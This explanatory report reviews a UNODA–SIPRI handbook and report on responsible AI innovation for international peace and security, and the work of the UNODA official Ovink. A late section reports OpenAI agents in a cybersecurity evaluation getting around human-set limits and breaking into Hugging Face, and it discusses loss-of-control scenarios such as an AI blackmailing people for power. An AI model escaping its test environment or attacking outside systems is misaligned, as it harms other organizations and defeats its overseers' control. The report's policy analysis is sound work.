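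Ovink takes a broader view of AGI in the closing post he wrote for UNODA on the project's blog. He includes AGI among several possibilities whose likelihood experts dispute, alongside the use of AI for political influence, and argues that responsible innovation would help with all of them. He also describes a gap in the rules. The EU's AI Act and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, exclude military uses, while the talks on autonomous weapons cover only those uses. A civilian tool that someone turns into a weapon can therefore escape both. Export controls partly fill this gap because they already apply to some transfers of AI technology, as Kolja Brockmann points out in an earlier post on the same blog. But those controls concern who receives a technology, and many AI developers barely consider them when deciding what to build or publish.

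## The 2025 handbook and report, and Ovink's current work

Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer wrote two publications for the EU-funded project in 2025. The *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* is for teachers, students and developers. The project's final report, which SIPRI published in November, is for governments, international organizations and others who work on AI policy. It is unknown who wrote which part of either text, so the arguments in both belong to all three authors. The final report carries a notice that its views are not the official views of SIPRI, UNODA or the EU.

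### The handbook

UNODA published the handbook on 31 July 2025 as number 45 in its Occasional Papers series. The handbook is meant to give AI practitioners the basic knowledge to understand, evaluate and reduce the risk that "irresponsible actors" divert or misuse civilian AI. UNODA intended it for educators who want to add the subject to their courses and for people reading on their own. UNODA and SIPRI had been testing teaching materials with practitioners since early 2023, partly in the student workshops.

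Much of the handbook is practical. UNODA's *The governance of AI and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter on existing rules, runs from page 25 to page 42. The next chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is a 21-page how-to guide.

The authors' November report reprints the handbook's description of responsible AI, which says an AI system should be safe, secure, legal, ethical, trustworthy, and socially desirable and sustainable. "Safe" means the system works as intended and its designers have limited the damage if it fails. "Secure" means it resists attack and misuse. A delivery drone that never crashes is safe, but it isn't secure if anyone can attach a grenade and send it into a crowd.

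Boulanin and colleagues divide responsible innovation into three tasks. Developers identify the risks and benefits of their work, evaluate how likely and how large they are, and use the results to guide or limit the design. Boulanin and colleagues want professors to do this with students in ordinary technical classes, and they proposed activities for it in the handbook.

A class could practise the three tasks using the November report's example of a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. Suppose a doctoral student wants to publish the code on GitHub. The class would first list who might use it. Rescue teams could search a flooded valley faster, but an army or an armed group could use the same code to coordinate an attack.

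The students then score the attack from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two scores, as in UNODA's model slides. They might give it 3 for likelihood, because an attacker would still need drones and skill, and 5 for impact, for a risk score of 15.

Finally, they look for ways to lower the score. Boulanin and colleagues suggest several for academics:

- ask peer reviewers about possible harm
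- consult the university's ethics board
- leave out the most dangerous details
- release a version with reduced capabilities
- check that research partners will not pass on sensitive work

The class might decide to release a version that controls only five drones. If that reduces the impact to 2, the score falls to 6. But a rescue team may need fifty drones, and if the limit is just a number in the code, anyone can change it. The student would have to withhold the part that makes large swarms possible, which would make it harder for other scientists to check the result.

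The example is easier than most because its military use is obvious. Doctoral students at the project's workshops said that it took a lot of imagination to see how theoretical work could cause harm. Researchers also have little reason to try, since universities promote them for publishing, not for caution. Junior scholars sometimes skip the ethics board even when they are required to consult it.

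*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) addresses the same problem within robotics. It aims to bring dual-use risks into the field's discussions of responsible research and, in the longer term, to encourage norms that keep robotics research open while reducing those risks.

### Misuse, accidents and structural change

Like the student workshops, the November report covers accidental and structural risks as well as misuse. Boulanin and colleagues call it an accident when people use AI as intended but cause unintended harm.

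They give three recent examples of misuse. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, someone released a fake recording in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate lost, though researchers still dispute whether the recording decided the result. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threats. Armed forces in Ukraine have used drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI on a massive scale, although the company opposes any military use of its products.

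People can misuse almost anything, and the authors give the example of the Islamic State group favouring Toyota pick-up trucks. They think AI is different because it lets people with little skill do what used to require experts, and on a much larger scale, and because it may create new ways to cause harm.

Accidents can happen when AI fails. Chatbots' mistakes can accumulate online until people no longer know what to believe, which could make it harder for a government to calm the public after a major cyberattack. Accidents can also happen when a technology works well. Social media algorithms built to show people what they like also increased political polarization. The authors put loss of control, in which AI becomes so capable that it escapes human control, in this second group.

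The structural risks they describe include mass unemployment, competition between great powers over advanced AI, and people losing the ability to make judgements they have handed to machines. AI also depends on minerals and low-paid data work, often from poorer countries, and this dependence can lead to unrest and conflicts over resources.

If companies publish their most capable models, armed groups can use them, but withholding them may lead states that lack such models to respond with trade measures or new weapons.

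### One remedy for three kinds of risk

Boulanin and colleagues argue that responsible innovation could prevent or reduce "most, if not all" of these risks because it is a method for finding problems rather than a list of known ones. A team that asks who could be harmed, and how, might discover that its translation software is useful for propaganda, makes dangerous errors in a crisis, or will put thousands of people out of work. Developers can therefore begin before experts agree on which danger is worst.

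The argument is strongest for misuse and technical failures, because developers can change the product. They can filter a chatbot's answers, limit who has access, or program a drone not to enter certain areas. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed ways to detect when someone has armed one.

Responsible innovation is much weaker against structural risks. The team with the translation software may predict the job losses correctly, but if it cancels the product, a competitor can sell a similar one. A developer's risk assessment also can't stop two governments from competing over AI. The authors accept that responsible innovation is not a "cure-all", but "most, if not all" is still too strong. For structural risks, the method mainly helps people notice a problem that governments would have to solve.

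### What the expert poll found

Experts from government, universities, civil society and industry rated their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. They were also asked whether generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was "game-changing" because it introduced new threats. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Type of misuse | Gave the top score | Average score | Called generative AI game-changing |
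|---|---|---|---|
| Political, such as deception or surveillance | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

The experts were still worried about physical attacks. Nine of the 14 gave them a 4, and nobody scored them below 2. Opinion was also more divided on which misuse should be the international community's main concern. Political misuse received 10 answers, cyberattacks 6 and physical attacks 5. Those 21 answers outnumber the people who rated any single type, so either more people answered this question or some chose more than one option.

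The poll is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The authors chose whom to invite, and a different 15 people could easily have produced a different ranking. "Political" misuse was also a broad category, covering surveillance, deception and persuasion. The poll measured only concern about misuse, so it cannot show how the participants would have ranked accidents or loss of control.

Boulanin and colleagues warn that experts judge risks partly by what they know best. AI researchers often worry that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, while biosecurity experts point out that the person would also need money, skill and the intention to use it. Researchers who study poorer countries tend to prioritize present inequality and environmental damage over superintelligent machines. Donors also influence the debate, and by some accounts they gave $110–130 million in 2024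 to work on speculative, existential risks from advanced AI.

### Why the authors don't trust companies to govern themselves

Large AI companies try to find dangers before they release a model. They give it standard tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and ask experts to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the authors that their precautions had helped them detect or quickly stop many kinds of misuse. This is the companies' own account, and they publish few details. Their representatives argued that publishing more could help attackers, which is plausible, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good.

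The tests also miss some kinds of misuse. Before releasing two early language models, OpenAI concentrated on malware and misleading political content, but users later used them to produce spam for a dubious medical product and role-play racist fantasies.

The authors' main objection is that responsible innovation is a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would benefit if all companies were careful, but competition gives each company a reason not to be.

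Suppose two companies are about to launch similar products. If both spend six months on safety testing, each earns $50 million. If only one tests, its rival launches first and earns $80 million, while the company that tested earns $20 million. If neither tests, accidents drive customers away and each earns $40 million. Whatever the other company does, each earns more by skipping the tests ($80 million instead of $50 million, or $40 million instead of $20 million). But if both skip them, each earns $10 million less than if both had tested. A rule requiring both companies to test solves the problem.

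Real companies also care about their reputations and may face lawsuits, so the incentive to skip tests is not always this strong. But the authors give some evidence of the pressure. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to release products sooner, and many of OpenAI's safety staff later left because they thought the company was not careful enough. Politics can also weaken commitments. In 2025 the new US administration revoked an order on AI safety, and Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions around the same time.

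The small companies the authors consulted said that dual-use risks were rarely a priority and that they couldn't afford full risk assessments. They asked for checklists and simple ways to screen customers. A strict rule designed for Google could be too expensive for them, so small companies would need help to meet a common minimum standard.

### The recommendations

The authors want professors to set an example in their own research, teach responsible innovation in technical courses and bring in other disciplines. Universities could also consider responsible practice when they promote staff, which would address the incentive problem more directly than another course.

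AI companies should reveal more about how they assess risks, support independent research on testing, and let approved outsiders examine their models without safety restrictions. Small companies could use free checklists or ask outside specialists for help. Industry bodies could pass on lessons from fields where failures can kill people.

The authors recommend that governments expand education in responsible AI, provide public facilities for independent testing, and support small companies. They want international organizations to coordinate their work and share testing resources with states that have none, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI to keep peace and security permanently on its agenda. They also suggest that UNODA, Ovink's own office, could take on a larger role by helping to coordinate work on AI across the treaties on nuclear, chemical, biological and certain conventional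 weapons.

The authors conclude that governments must ensure minimum standards because voluntary efforts are not enough, but none of their three recommendations to states is a binding requirement. For example, a public testing centre would help a company that wants to test its model, but would not require its rivals to do the same.

The authors may have been trying to be realistic. They describe a US government that had lost interest in international coordination, and they emphasise that states can begin without a new treaty. Their proposals are easier to adopt for that reason, but they leave most of the competition problem unsolved.

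### The report after the Hugging Face break-in

Boulanin and colleagues classed a superintelligent AI escaping human control as a speculative risk and called the scenario "highly contested". They reported warnings from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others, and the view of many people in AI that the idea was implausible and a distraction. Their account was more balanced than Ovink's earlier essay, which treated attention to AGI mainly as a distraction from misuse.

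Eight months later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that AI agents can get around limits set by humans and attack an outside organization without being superintelligent.

The incident fits the authors' definition of an accident rather than misuse, because the attack came from the agents under test and not from a malicious user. But their discussion of accidents went almost directly from chatbot errors and social media algorithms to superintelligence, and the break-in falls somewhere between them.

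The incident weakens the claim that work on loss of control is a distraction from real harm, but it does not prove the extreme version of the scenario. One example in the report is an AI that seizes critical infrastructure and blackmails people into giving it more power. Breaking into one company's systems is much less extreme. People still disagree about whether more capable systems would try to gain power and whether people could stop them.

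The authors' case against self-governance is now stronger, because a leading company failed to contain its own agents during a test and the failure harmed another organization. The authors had also warned that agents, which can act for long periods without human guidance, would need their own tests and safeguards.

Their advice on testing now needs an addition. Evaluation is one of their main ways to discover dangers, but in this case the danger arose during the evaluation. If companies let outsiders test models without safety restrictions, as the authors recommend, someone first has to check that the models cannot get out of the test environment.

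### Ovink's current responsibilities

According to UNODA's biography, Ovink works on both the office's regional disarmament and its science and technology briefs. He specialises in responsible innovation, military AI, disarmament education, and how new technologies affect arms control. Neither this biography nor SIPRI's profile of him is dated, but the authors' note in the November 2025 report confirms that he still led the office's work on responsible innovation in AI.

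He also belongs to an IEEE Standards Association research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems, though UNODA does not describe his role there. UNODA calls him a frequent speaker on military AI. For instance, he took part in a panel at the 2020 Stockholm Security Conference with Raja Chatila, who later advised the EU-funded project.

Ovink's visit to Princeton on 13 October 2025 appears to be his latest dated public appearance. He met young researchers and technical experts at the university's programme on Science and Global Security, which has long researched arms control. They discussed responsible AI development and how risk management could help protect international peace. UNODA wanted to connect the ethics and governance of AI and robotics with the programme's decades of experience bringing science into policy.

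Much less is public about his work in 2026. The November report is the most recent publication with his name on it in SIPRI's list of AI publications up to February 2026. The EU-funded project was due to end on 31 March after its extension, and no successor seems to have been announced.

The UN has paid more attention to both sides of his brief. In July, Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) links the appeal to powerful chips designed for civilian use ending up on the battlefield. Boulanin and colleagues had complained that such problems fell between UN institutions, so the appearance of this one at a general meeting on AI is some progress.

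In October the UN also launched an initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Ovink's specialisms would suit him to work on it, but it is unconfirmed whether he does or whether he has any role in the General Assembly's own work on military AI.
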